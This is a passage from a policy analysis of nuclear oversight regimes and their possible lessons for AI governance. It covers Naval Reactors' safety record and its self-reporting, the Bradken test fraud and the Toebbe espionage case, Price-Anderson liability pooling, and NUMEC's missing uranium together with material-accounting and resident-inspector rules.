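NASA called Naval Reactors a "world-class" organisation, but based this praise largely on what the office told its visitors. The 2003 volume drew mainly on a handful of meetings, and a Naval Reactors official helped to write and check the description. The comparison with the shuttle programme also favours the office because, as NASA noted, naval reactors have wide safety margins and leave operators time to respond, while a fault on a shuttle can destroy it within moments. By 2003 the office had learned from 5,400 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), far more experience than the shuttle programme had.

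### The safety record and who keeps it

Naval Reactors had no reactor accident in those 5,400 reactor-years. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) gives later figures. At the end of 2025 the Navy operated 69 nuclear submarines, 12 nuclear aircraft carriers and three training ships. Nobody in the programme has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. The legal limit is 5 rem, which the office adopted in 1967, 27 years before federal rules required it. The combined dose of all workers and sailors in 2025 was about 2 per cent of the 1966 peak, although the fleet is larger now.

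Radioactive releases to the environment have also been low. According to *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), the ships and their bases have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year within 12 miles of shore since 1971. That is less than the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on a half-acre plot.

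All of these authors work for Naval Reactors, and its director approved both volumes. Outsiders have checked parts of the record. Federal health researchers found in 1983 that the dose records at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, a government yard, were complete. In 1991 Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), spent 14 months on the programme's Energy Department sites and found no significant deficiencies. The Environmental Protection Agency surveyed US harbours, and its results agreed with the Navy's. The NRC reviews new reactor designs. These checks make wholesale falsification unlikely, but the two investigations of radiation records are more than 30 years old.

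The office also decides what goes into the record. Its table of radiation injury claims lists 1,902, of which 73 succeeded, and the Navy considers all 73 awards unjustified. Since 2023 the table has omitted new claims by veterans. In 2025 alone veterans filed 1,640 and the Department of Veterans Affairs granted 128. The Navy's medical argument is reasonable, since 89 per cent of these claimants had lifetime doses below 1 rem, but the table leaves out the 128 awards, which Mueller and colleagues disclose in a footnote.

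The office estimates that cleaning up contamination at four government sites will cost a further $6.5 billion, according to a GAO review covered in ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026).

The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines with everyone aboard, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968. It does not count either loss as a reactor accident. Its inquiry into *Thresher* concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and that flooding then cut off the submarine's power. The Navy responded by creating a separate programme, SUBSAFE, which requires documents proving that the parts that keep water out meet their specifications.

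### Thirty-two years of false steel tests

A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, defeated that programme with false documents. Elaine Thomas, its director of metallurgy, falsified strength and toughness tests on steel castings from 1985 to 2017, according to AP's *Metallurgist Gets 2.5 Years for Faking Tests on Sub Parts*. Electric Boat and Newport News used the castings in submarine hulls. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that she falsified results for more than 240 production runs, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. The castings affected 30 submarines.

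A laboratory employee, not a Navy audit, caught the fraud in May 2017 after noticing that someone had altered test cards. The foundry's owner, Bradken, told the Navy about the discrepancies but suggested that they were not fraud. Bradken later admitted that this had delayed the Navy's investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). Thomas went to prison for 30 months. By then the Navy had spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the steel, and it still has to monitor some of the parts.

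Thomas had in effect been granting the foundry exceptions that only the Navy could grant. Naval Reactors was not responsible for this steel, because another part of the Navy sets the rules for hulls, but the case bears on its methods because it relies on the same kind of documentary proof. An auditor who compares a certificate with a specification will pass a well-made forgery, but an independent laboratory that retests samples of the metal has a good chance of catching it. In 2003, 18 years into the fraud, NASA suggested SUBSAFE's audits as a possible model for its own programmes.

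### Rules on information and foreigners

The Navy restricts access to naval nuclear propulsion information, which covers the design, manufacture, testing, operation and repair of its propulsion plants, whether or not the details are classified. Even to see unclassified details, a person must be a US citizen and need the information for their work. Green card holders count as foreigners. A shipyard therefore cannot give a Canadian engineer an unclassified drawing of a reactor pump without the government's permission. The government can make exceptions by treaty, and has made them for Britain since 1958 and for Australia since 2022.

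These restrictions do not cover every important supplier for nuclear submarines. Bradken, the Navy's leading source of high-strength cast steel for hulls, was owned by an Australian subsidiary of Japan's Hitachi Construction Machinery.

### The Toebbe case

Jonathan Toebbe met every condition. He was a US citizen, had worked on naval reactors since 2012, and held a Top Secret clearance and the Energy Department's Q clearance. On 1 April 2020 he mailed a sample of secret reactor documents to a foreign government and offered to sell more. The government had renewed his Top Secret clearance a week earlier, as FBI agent Justin Van Tromp noted in *Criminal Complaint* (2021).

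The FBI learned of the offer almost nine months later, when its attaché in the country obtained the package. An undercover agent then posed as the buyer and paid Toebbe $100,000 in cryptocurrency. Toebbe left memory cards at agreed hiding places, with one card inside half a peanut butter sandwich. The cards held design details of the reactors in Virginia-class submarines, which the Navy expects to use until at least 2060.

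Toebbe wrote to the agent that he had collected the papers over several years and carried them past security checkpoints a few pages at a time. He offered the full set, more than 5,000 sheets, for $5 million. He also wrote that he had taken the training on how to spot a disloyal colleague and made sure to show none of the signs. If he had picked a government that wanted the material, the FBI might never have heard of him. The Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Wife Sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses* reports that he was sentenced to more than 19 years in prison and his wife Diana, who acted as lookout, to more than 21.

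Toebbe worked for the Navy itself, so keeping the secrets inside the government would not have stopped him. His clearances had required screening for past conduct and known risks, but neither that screening nor the checkpoints revealed what he was taking.

### Britain licenses its submarine firms

Britain gives private firms more of the legal responsibility. Rolls-Royce makes submarine reactors in Derby, BAE Systems builds the submarines in Barrow-in-Furness, and Babcock maintains them at Devonport. Each company has a subsidiary that holds a nuclear site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the civil regulator. The licence has 36 standard conditions on matters such as staff training, emergency plans and changes to the plant. The regulator can withhold permission for the next stage of work and can prosecute the company.

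British licensing law does not cover reactors aboard submarines. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, part of the Ministry of Defence, supervises those reactors and the Navy's own bases. At Devonport it therefore works alongside the civil nuclear regulator, which deals mainly with the dockyard, while the defence regulator deals mainly with the submarine in it.

This gives a body outside the defence ministry the power to stop work at private sites, which no outside nuclear regulator has at the American shipyards. But the two regulators must manage the boundary between their roles, and the defence regulator still answers to the ministry that wants the submarines. Two regulators can also still miss faults. British newspapers reported in 2023 that Devonport workers had glued broken bolt heads back on in the reactor compartment of HMS *Vanguard*. The fault was found when one fell off during an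 inspection.

### Conditions that make contracts work

Naval Reactors can dictate terms because firms have no other customer for these reactors. But the Navy also depends on the firms. It has only one maker of reactor cores and two private yards that can build nuclear submarines, so it could not easily drop any of them over a serious breach. Prosecutors in the Bradken fraud case agreed to drop the charge against the company after three years if it reformed its controls.

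The reactors are also used only to power warships and train their crews, so the office can forbid every other use and keep foreigners out without destroying a commercial market. The same secrecy would cost far more for a company that builds power stations and exports its designs.

The approval process suits a technology that changes slowly. Naval Reactors developed 27 plant designs between 1948 and 2003 and installed them in 210 ships. Designers were supposed to change an existing design only for a clear benefit, so the lessons of one plant usually applied to the next. It is reasonable to circulate a letter to every specialist before deciding on a valve that will stay in service for decades.

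The government also has to understand the technology as well as the firms do. In 2003 the office had about 300 engineers at headquarters. The director interviewed every candidate, and new engineers committed to five years and spent six months at a reactor school. The director could call on two laboratories with about 5,500 staff, who worked only on naval reactors. Taxpayers had funded this expertise since the first naval reactor, whereas if firms operated AI under government contract, most of the expertise would initially be inside the firms.

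## Since 1957: insurance, liability caps and government indemnity

The 1954 Act let companies build reactors but did not specify who would pay if a reactor contaminated a city. In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the Atomic Energy Commission that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers had no past accidents on which to base a price and only a handful of reactors across which to spread a loss. By pooling their resources they could offer $60 million of cover, less than 1 per cent of the estimated property damage.

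Reactor builders were worried too, since the victims of an accident could sue the maker of a faulty pump as well as the power company. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study written for Energy Department contractors, covers the 1956 congressional hearings, where Charles Weaver of Westinghouse testified that the government had promised to cover nuclear claims arising from the company's naval work. But the promise depended on whether funds were available, did not extend to liabilities that arose after the work was done, and left out Westinghouse's suppliers. Companies that built their own power stations had no such promise.

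Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which President Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1957. Owners of large reactors had to buy all the insurance they could get, the government promised up to $500 million on top, and total claims were capped at the combined $560 million. Congress has extended the Act several times, most recently in 2024, to the end of 2065. A reactor that has cover by then keeps it for as long as it operates. Congress made no such arrangement for pathogens, so people harmed by stolen anthrax had to bring ordinary negligence claims.

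### Paying for a $10 billion accident

The government no longer promises $500 million for accidents at large power reactors. In 1975 Congress required reactor owners to share the cost of any accident that exhausts the plant's own insurance. Each owner pays a retrospective premium after the accident, initially set at $5 million per reactor. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the NRC (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), dates the end of the federal promise to November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its licence. By then, premiums of $5 million for each of the 80 reactors and $160 million of insurance would have provided $560 million without public money.

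The amounts are now much larger. Each site must have $500 million of liability insurance, for which the average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The $500 million is a lifetime limit for the site, according to the pool's *Insurance*, so earlier claims reduce what is left.

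Above that, owners pay up to $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme, wherever the accident happened. If a court finds that this may fall short, they pay up to 5 per cent more. The total is about $16.3 billion, and the companies owe nothing beyond it. If damages exceed that total, the President must send Congress a compensation plan, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Ordinary property insurance in the United States excludes nuclear accidents, so people who live near a plant cannot claim on their own policies.

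Suppose an accident at one plant leads to $10 billion of valid claims:

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide | Share of the $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | The insurers' pool | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 5 per cent surcharge | The same owners | $0.75 billion | – |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No set amount | – |

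The $9.5 billion works out at $100 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion, and the owner of the damaged plant would pay the same rate as everyone else. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the industry would pay about $2.35 billion a year for four years and the last $114 million in the fifth. A federal court would have to approve a plan for which claims to pay first. Taxpayers would pay nothing, but if the same accident cost $20 billion, Congress would have to find the last $3.7 billion or leave victims without it.

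### The bargain with the victims

People living near two planned power stations in the Carolinas challenged the cap, and a federal judge struck it down in 1977. The Supreme Court reversed the next year in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. It held that an assured fund, together with Congress's commitment to act if the fund ran out, was a fair substitute for the right to sue a company that might go bankrupt. The neighbours had standing to sue only because the Court accepted that the stations would probably not be built without the cap.

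The Court also gave weight to a 1966 rule. If the government declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", one that does substantial damage off the site, the companies must waive most of their usual defences. They cannot argue that they took reasonable care, that the victim was partly to blame or that something unforeseeable intervened. Victims have at least three years to sue from the day they discover the harm. They must still prove that the accident caused the harm, which is difficult for a cancer that has many other causes.

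In countries that follow the Paris Convention of 1960 or the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without proof of fault, and victims cannot sue anyone else. In the United States, victims can sue others because state law still decides who is liable, but the same insurance or indemnity covers whoever is found liable. Senators in 1957 gave the example of an airline whose badly maintained plane crashes into a reactor. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) calls the American approach "economic channeling" and the conventions' approach "legal channeling". A third treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, has been in force since 2015 and allows the United States to keep its system. It would provide up to about $57 million in additional compensation for an American accident.

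The difference can still matter to outsiders, who might have to defend themselves in an American court. In 2026 Japan's plan to help finance $40 billion of small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama stalled because its lenders feared liability for an accident. US officials had assured the lenders verbally that they would not be liable, but had not put this in legal terms, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which reproduces a Financial Times report.

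Japan, Germany, Switzerland and Finland put no cap on an operator's liability. Unlimited liability protects victims only as far as the operator can pay, and after the Fukushima disaster of 2011 the Japanese government had to provide money.

### Fuel plants and small reactors

The Act lets the NRC decide whether most fuel plants must carry liability insurance. The NRC has required it only for plants that process plutonium or make plutonium fuel, which must carry $200 million. The government covers claims above that, up to the old limit of $560 million. Ordinary uranium fuel plants don't have to carry this insurance, presumably because an accident there would mainly threaten workers. An enrichment plant built after 1990, such as Urenco's in New Mexico, must carry liability insurance in an amount the NRC sets, but gets no federal indemnity.

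Small power reactors also remain on the 1957 terms. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors designed by NuScale. Because each reactor is below 100 megawatts, one policy of up to $74 million would cover the whole plant, its owner would pay no retrospective premiums, and the government would pay the remaining claims up to $560 million. Federal indemnity is therefore still available for some of the newest designs, although it has ended for the old, large reactors with long operating records.

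### Contractors, shipyards and warships

The Energy Department pays nuclear claims against its contractors from the first dollar, up to $16.6 billion per accident. The contractors buy no insurance for this risk, and American Nuclear Insurers has repeatedly refused to sell them any because of the contamination and litigation at the Department's old sites. This indemnity also covers subcontractors, suppliers and anyone else who may be liable, even for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

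The Department's indemnity also covers work done under a Department contract at NRC-licensed plants to which the NRC has not applied the Act. BWX Technologies can therefore tell its investors that the government has assumed the risk of public claims from its naval fuel work. Coverage is less certain for the five firms that the Department chose to receive surplus plutonium. The Department says that selling radioactive material does not by itself bring the buyer's later business under the indemnity. Depending on the terms of the final agreements, either $16.6 billion or $560 million could be available to pay claims from a plutonium accident.

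The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did not cover the Defense Department's contractors. A year later Congress passed Public Law 85-804, which lets agencies with defence functions indemnify their contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks. Agencies can choose whether to do so, whereas Price-Anderson has required the Energy Department to indemnify its contractors since 1988. Victims also do worse under Public Law 85-804 because the contractor keeps all its legal defences, no special procedure gathers the claims in one court, and suppliers are not automatically covered.

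For a year from August 1987, the Energy Department could offer only this weaker promise in new contracts, because Congress had let the department's Price-Anderson authority lapse. The University of California accepted it and kept running Los Alamos and two other laboratories. General Electric turned down a contract for nuclear power units. The lapse is rare evidence on whether firms need the Act. Some evidently did not need it, although the university's only alternative was to close three laboratories, and everyone expected Congress to restore the old terms.

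In a separate resolution in 1974, Congress declared that the United States would pay for injury or damage proven to result from a reactor accident on one of its warships, unless combat or insurrection caused the accident. Claimants need not prove fault, and there is no cap on payments. The President can pay from contingency funds or ask Congress for the money. The resolution was meant partly to reassure foreign governments whose ports the ships visit. The Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident, so nobody knows how quickly the government would pay.

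### Three Mile Island

The largest test of the insurance so far began on 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, the insurers were ready to advance them living expenses. Some families later returned a total of several thousand dollars they had not spent. The insurers also paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses.

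By the time litigation over the 1979 Three Mile Island accident ended in 2003, insurers had spent $71 million, including $29 million on expenses rather than compensation. The other reactor owners paid nothing, because the plant's own insurance was enough. The NRC decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the companies kept their legal defences. The courts dismissed claims by about 2,000 people who blamed the accident for their illnesses, because there was not enough evidence that they had received high enough doses of radiation.

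Cleaning up the reactor took about 12 years and cost some $973 million, far more than the public received in compensation. Liability insurance does not pay for such cleanup, so the NRC now requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance at each site.

### Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee

Karen Silkwood worked in the laboratory of a plutonium fuel plant in Oklahoma that Kerr-McGee ran under a federal licence. In November 1974 she and her flat were found to be contaminated with plutonium, and she died in a car crash days later. Nobody ever established how the plutonium left the plant. Her estate sued, and a jury awarded $505,000 for the contamination and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others.

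Kerr-McGee argued that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, so a state jury could not punish a company that had largely followed federal rules. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four in January 1984. Price-Anderson had not applied to the plant at the time, but the majority took the Act's history as evidence that Congress expected injured people to sue under state law. The company could still contest the award on other grounds, and settled in 1986 for $1.38 million.

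The ruling means that a federal licence does not by itself protect a firm from punitive damages. But in 1988 Congress barred such damages where the government has to pay under an indemnity, so that taxpayers would not bear the punishment. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, it is unclear whether this protects every firm with an indemnity agreement or only those facing claims that would actually be paid with public money.

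### Rocky Flats and the 1988 penalties

Deciding whom to punish was even harder in the case of Energy Department contractors, because the government pays the claims against them in full. In the mid-1980s some members of Congress wanted the government to recover its payments from contractors guilty of gross negligence or worse. According to Brown, the contractors replied that courts could not reliably distinguish degrees of negligence, and several threatened to stop working for the Department. The House rejected the proposal 226 to 193 in July 1987.

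Congress settled on fines the next year. The Department could fine a contractor up to $100,000 a day for breaking nuclear safety rules, and people who broke them knowingly and wilfully faced criminal penalties. The law exempted from the fines seven named contractors, including universities that ran laboratories. Congress ended the exemption in 2005 but capped a non-profit contractor's fines for any year at the fees it received that year.

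FBI and Environmental Protection Agency agents raided the Department's Rocky Flats plant near Denver on 6 June 1989, before the Department had written the procedures for these fines. Dow Chemical and then Rockwell had made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons there since the 1950s. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to breaking environmental laws and paid a fine of $18.5 million.

Neighbouring landowners sued both companies in 1990 because plutonium from the plant had reached their land and lowered its value. They won a $926 million judgment in 2008, but an appeals court overturned it because the jury could reach its verdict without finding the kind of damage that Price-Anderson requires. In 2015 the same court let the landowners proceed under Colorado nuisance law, and in 2016 the companies settled for $375 million, which the Energy Department reimbursed. Rockwell kept its indemnity despite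 its criminal conviction, and the fine it paid from its own funds was about a twentieth of the settlement.

The Energy Department argues that its indemnity has cost less than insurance would have. In 1998 the insurers' pool estimated that it could offer each contractor at most $200 million of cover, for premiums of $500,000 to $2 million a year. With 60 main contractors, the Department would have paid $30 million to $120 million a year for about 2 per cent of the cover it was promising. The argument is sound but limited, because it rests on a period without a catastrophe, when insurance always looks like a bad buy.

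### What the cap is worth

Critics call the cap on commercial reactors a subsidy, because owners pay nothing for protection from claims above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) valued this protection at $60 million per reactor a year before 1982 and $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. They inferred the risk of large accidents from the price of the available insurance and assumed that the worst accident would cost $10 billion. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) found an error in the calculation and cut the later figure to $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office used a figure of about $600,000, less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from a new reactor, and warned that the true value could be much higher or lower.

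The estimates vary so widely because they depend on how many core accidents would be as costly as Fukushima. Arceneaux and colleagues give a 5 per cent chance of damage to a reactor core within ten years, apparently for all US reactors together, and put the damage from Fukushima at over $200 billion. If one core accident in a hundred were that costly, expected damage above the $16.3 billion cap would be roughly $9 million a year, or about $97,000 per reactor. If one in ten were, it would be about $970,000 per reactor. There have been too few accidents to say which is closer, and a real insurer would charge extra for the uncertainty. The earlier assumption of a $10 billion worst case now looks far too low.

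Critics also argue that owners who do not face the full cost of an accident will take less care. This effect would begin well below the cap, because once damage passes $500 million, the owner of a single reactor pays only one ninety-fifth of each further dollar, even if it was at fault. But the owner would also lose the reactor, which may be worth billions, and it is subject to NRC inspection regardless of its insurance.

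Defenders of pooling reply that the other owners, who pay nearly all the rest, have good reason to watch one another. In 1979 the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams, including engineers from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. The insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves considers these grades when setting premiums. American Nuclear Insurers also inspects its customers, and refunds part of their premiums if claims across the industry stay low.

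Some evidence suggests that this works. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then wrote to the owner's board that its management was at fault, and the company's top two executives left. But the institute had known of problems at the plant for years, and the plant stayed open until the NRC acted.

It is also unclear how much of the policing results from shared liability. Owners had been liable for one another's accidents since 1975 but set up the institute only after Three Mile Island, which cost them nothing under the scheme. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees gives more weight to their fear that another accident anywhere would turn the public and the NRC against the whole industry. The retrospective premium is also the same however safely a plant is run. It is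 affordable only because so many reactors share the total, which is a problem for proposals to copy the Act for AI, where there are only a few frontier developers. If five developers split the $9.5 billion in the example equally, each would owe $1.9 billion, compared with $100 million for each reactor.

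## Since 1965: missing uranium, material accounting and resident inspectors

When the Atomic Energy Commission wrote the first licensing rules in 1955, it considered telling firms how to guard and account for their uranium and plutonium, but decided against both. According to GAO's *Review of Accountability Controls* (1967), the Commission expected licensees to look after the material as "prudent businessmen" because it was expensive, they had to pay for whatever they lost, and thieves faced severe penalties. The rules required only records of what each firm received, held and shipped.

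This suited a Commission that was trying to attract companies to a new industry. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, by the NRC historians Walker and Wellock (2010), quotes Commissioner Willard Libby, who worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

The price of uranium was a poor guide to the danger of losing it. One licensee's stock of 1,625 kilograms of uranium-235 was worth about $19.5 million at the end of 1966, or $12,000 a kilogram. Losing five kilograms, enough to put a site in today's top hazard class, would have cost that firm $60,000. A charge of that size gives managers good reason to recover uranium from dust and scrap. It does little to deter an employee tempted to steal uranium, who would not have to pay the charge, or a government that wants a bomb and would pay several times the price.

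### What went missing at Apollo

The licensee was the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), which had processed uranium at Apollo, Pennsylvania, since 1957. In the spring of 1965 it was finishing a large contract for Westinghouse. *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago* (Thomas, 2017) describes the product as fuel for a nuclear rocket meant to fly to Mars. NUMEC could not account for all the enriched uranium it had received. The Commission sent inspectors while stocks at the plant were low, which made the count easier. In one investigation, the Commission attributed 84 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to known processing losses and could not explain another 94 kilograms.

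The Commission thought the losses had built up since the plant opened, because NUMEC had understated them on one contract after another. On this view, the uranium settled in equipment or left with the waste. NUMEC called the work on one unusual contract "an extremely dirty and dusty process", and a Westinghouse official confirmed that nobody had comparable experience to judge it by. Thomas suggests that the only way to find out where the uranium went may be to dig up the old dump where the company buried its waste.

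The other explanation is that somebody sent the uranium to Israel for its secret bomb programme. Suspicion fell on NUMEC's head, Zalman Shapiro, who had business ties in Israel, but prosecutors never charged him. According to Best's request for government records, *NUMEC/Apollo Affair NRC* (2016), the CIA told senior NRC staff in February 1976 that it believed the uranium had gone to Israel. Congress's auditors reviewed the affair again in 1978, in a secret report that is now public. According to FAS's *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010), the report deepened the mystery.

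The CIA's belief carries some weight, but the agency has never published its full evidence. A plant that measured its waste badly would have recorded a shortage even if nothing had been stolen. NUMEC's records did not link losses to a particular job, part of the plant or date, so the auditors could not trace the uranium in 1967, only two years later. The company paid the government $929,000 for the loss, as the 1955 policy intended, but nobody knew where the uranium was.

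GAO also blamed the Commission, whose inspectors had found the same weaknesses in NUMEC's records for years. The Commission had responded mainly with encouragement and suggestions. GAO thought a resident inspector would have been appropriate.

### Guards and a defined attacker

The Commission reviewed its policy in May 1966 and decided to rely less on the value of the material. In January 1967 it approved rules that required certain licensees to write down their accounting procedures and take inventory at least once a year.

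Good material accounting reveals a theft only after it has happened. In 1970 a 14-year-old in Orlando, Florida, threatened to destroy the city with a hydrogen bomb unless it paid him $1 million. The threat was a hoax, but officials reportedly could not rule out a theft of nuclear material, because plants routinely had some they could not account for. *Safeguards Against Nuclear Theft*, a law article from the 1970s, includes the hoax among the cases it uses to discuss who might steal such material. In the early 1970s the Commission began to require fences, alarms and armed guards at sites with enough material for a bomb.

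The NRC took over this work when it opened in January 1975. Licensed nuclear sites had reported 99 threats and acts of violence since 1969, and the NRC's own consultants had criticised the protection of nuclear material. A year later, the NRC began a special review of the plants that held highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Its joint task force with ERDA, the agency then in charge of nuclear weapons and research, drew up plans for protecting each site against theft.

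The design basis threat dates from this period. It describes the attackers that a site must be able to defeat, including their weapons and tactics. Power reactors must stop them from causing a release of radiation. The two Category I fuel plants, Nuclear Fuel Services and BWXT, must also stop them from stealing uranium. For a quarter of a century the NRC assumed at most three attackers with automatic rifles and one accomplice inside, according to *The NRC's Dirty Little Secret* by the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a California group that campaigned for stronger security. The NRC assumed a larger force after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and keeps the details secret.

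With a defined attacker, a company knows what to build and train for, and inspectors have a standard to test it against. The definition also limits what the company has to do. Reactor owners, for instance, do not have to defend against an attack by a foreign state, which is the government's job. The weakness is that someone has to choose the number of attackers, and each additional one costs the industry money.

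### Balancing the books

Material accounting works like a shop's stocktaking. Under NRC guidance, staff work out the inventory difference each time they take stock:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

NUMEC had no uranium-235 when it started in 1957. By the end of 1966 it had received about 21,750 kilograms and shipped 19,865, so it should have had 1,885 kilograms left, but it had only 1,625. The difference of 260 kilograms, 1.2 per cent of what it had received, is larger than the figures from the earlier investigation because it includes both explained and unexplained losses and covers more time.

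No large plant's books balance exactly, because scales and chemical tests have small errors and some uranium sticks to pipes and filters. The plant therefore estimates a standard error, the typical difference that measurement errors alone would produce. For some research operations with Category I quantities, the eCFR requires a balance for each batch or each month, whichever comes sooner. Staff must investigate a difference of more than 300 grams of uranium-235, or 200 grams of plutonium or uranium-233, if it is also more than three times the standard error.

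An invented example shows how this works:

| Monthly balance | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 40.00 kg |
| Receipts | + 12.00 kg |
| Shipments | − 9.50 kg |
| Stock according to the books | 42.50 kg |
| Closing stock, as measured | − 42.05 kg |
| Inventory difference | 0.45 kg |

If the standard error is 120 grams, the alarm limit is 360 grams. The difference of 450 grams exceeds both that limit and the fixed limit of 300 grams, so staff must investigate. If the standard error is 200 grams, the alarm limit rises to 600 grams and the same difference needs no investigation. A plant could therefore avoid alarms by measuring badly. To prevent this, the regulations also restrict the standard error. According to FindLaw's copy of the rules, plants in one lower class must file a report if their standard error exceeds 0.125 per cent of their active inventory, which is roughly the material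 that passed through their measurements in the period.

A limit of three standard errors is a compromise between missed thefts and false alarms. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, they alone will produce an apparent loss that large about once in 740 balances. But with the example's limit of 360 grams, the test would detect a theft of exactly 360 grams only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger.

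A thief who takes small amounts over a long period is less likely to be caught. Someone who took 100 grams a month from this plant would need 50 months to collect five kilograms and would trigger the alarm in about 1.5 per cent of months. If the errors in the balances were independent of one another, the chance of at least one alarm in that time would be about 53 per cent, and managers might dismiss a single alarm as a bad measurement.

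The rules therefore also require staff to look for a pattern across balances, and to find the cause if the differences within one inventory period add up to more than three "formula kilograms". Three formula kilograms are 3 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 1.2 kilograms of plutonium, because plutonium and uranium-233 count at 2.5 times their weight. Five formula kilograms make a "formula quantity", the Category I threshold. In six months the patient thief would have taken only 600 grams of uranium-235, far below the three-kilogram limit, so plants also need other defences, such as seals on containers and searches at the exits. The arithmetic also assumes that theft reduces the amount left behind, but copying a file leaves the original in place.

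Limits for power-station fuel are much looser, because the uranium must be enriched further before anyone can make a bomb from it. A plant that handles this fuel must keep twice the standard error of its measurements below 9,000 grams of uranium-235 or 0.25 per cent of active inventory, whichever is greater, and take stock at least once a year (FindLaw has the text). At 5 per cent enrichment, 180 kilograms of uranium contains 9,000 grams of uranium-235.

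### Inspectors with an office at the plant

The NRC may inspect a licensee's material, premises and records at any reasonable time. Fuel plants must give inspectors free office space if the NRC requests it. They must also let resident inspectors in as promptly as they do their own employees. At power reactors, staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

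Eleven years after GAO suggested a resident inspector for NUMEC, the NRC began stationing resident inspectors at power reactors. The Category I fuel plants now have them too. NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) describes them as generalists who watch daily work, follow up problems and are usually the first to investigate an accident. Specialists from a regional office do the detailed inspections, which cover subjects such as guards and the prevention of accidental chain reactions. Inspectors should spend at least 50 hours a year at each site on weekends, on holidays or between about 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., and should vary their visits so that staff can't predict them.

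An inspector who works beside the same people for years may come to see things their way. Resident inspectors must therefore spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, and must normally leave after ten years, a limit that was seven years until June 2026. In 2025 the NRC let sites with a single resident inspector go ten consecutive working days without cover, up from six. Longer postings and fewer trips to provide cover save money, and an inspector with ten years at a plant knows it well, but both changes weaken safeguards that the NRC had thought necessary.

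When inspectors find a violation, the NRC assigns it one of four severity levels. Level IV is for violations with little or no potential for harm, and Level I is for those that caused or could have caused serious consequences. According to NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, the mildest response is a notice of violation, which the company must answer. The NRC can also impose fines or, more severely, issue orders that change, suspend or revoke the licence. For power reactors, it also rates most findings by colour, from green to red. Worse ratings bring extra inspections and can lead to an order to shut down.

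The NRC rarely gets near the top of this ladder. In 2025 it carried out 162 security inspections and made 64 findings, rating 62 of them green or Level IV. At the two Category I plants it found three Level IV violations, all concerning access control. The public cannot judge these ratings because the NRC keeps the details secret.

Inspectors made 48 per cent fewer findings than in 2024, although the number of inspections fell by only 10 per cent. The NRC points to far fewer findings in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and to a change in its methods. In June 2025 it had told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items that its procedures require, unless a plant performed badly. The fall in findings may therefore reflect less checking as well as improvements at the plants.

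### The 2006 spill at Nuclear Fuel Services

On 6 March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked from a transfer line at Nuclear Fuel Services into a glovebox (an enclosure that workers reach into through built-in gloves) and onto the floor. Workers then discovered a nearby elevator pit that the plant's safety controls did not cover. Nobody was hurt, but the NRC later acknowledged that uranium could have collected in the pit and started an accidental chain reaction.

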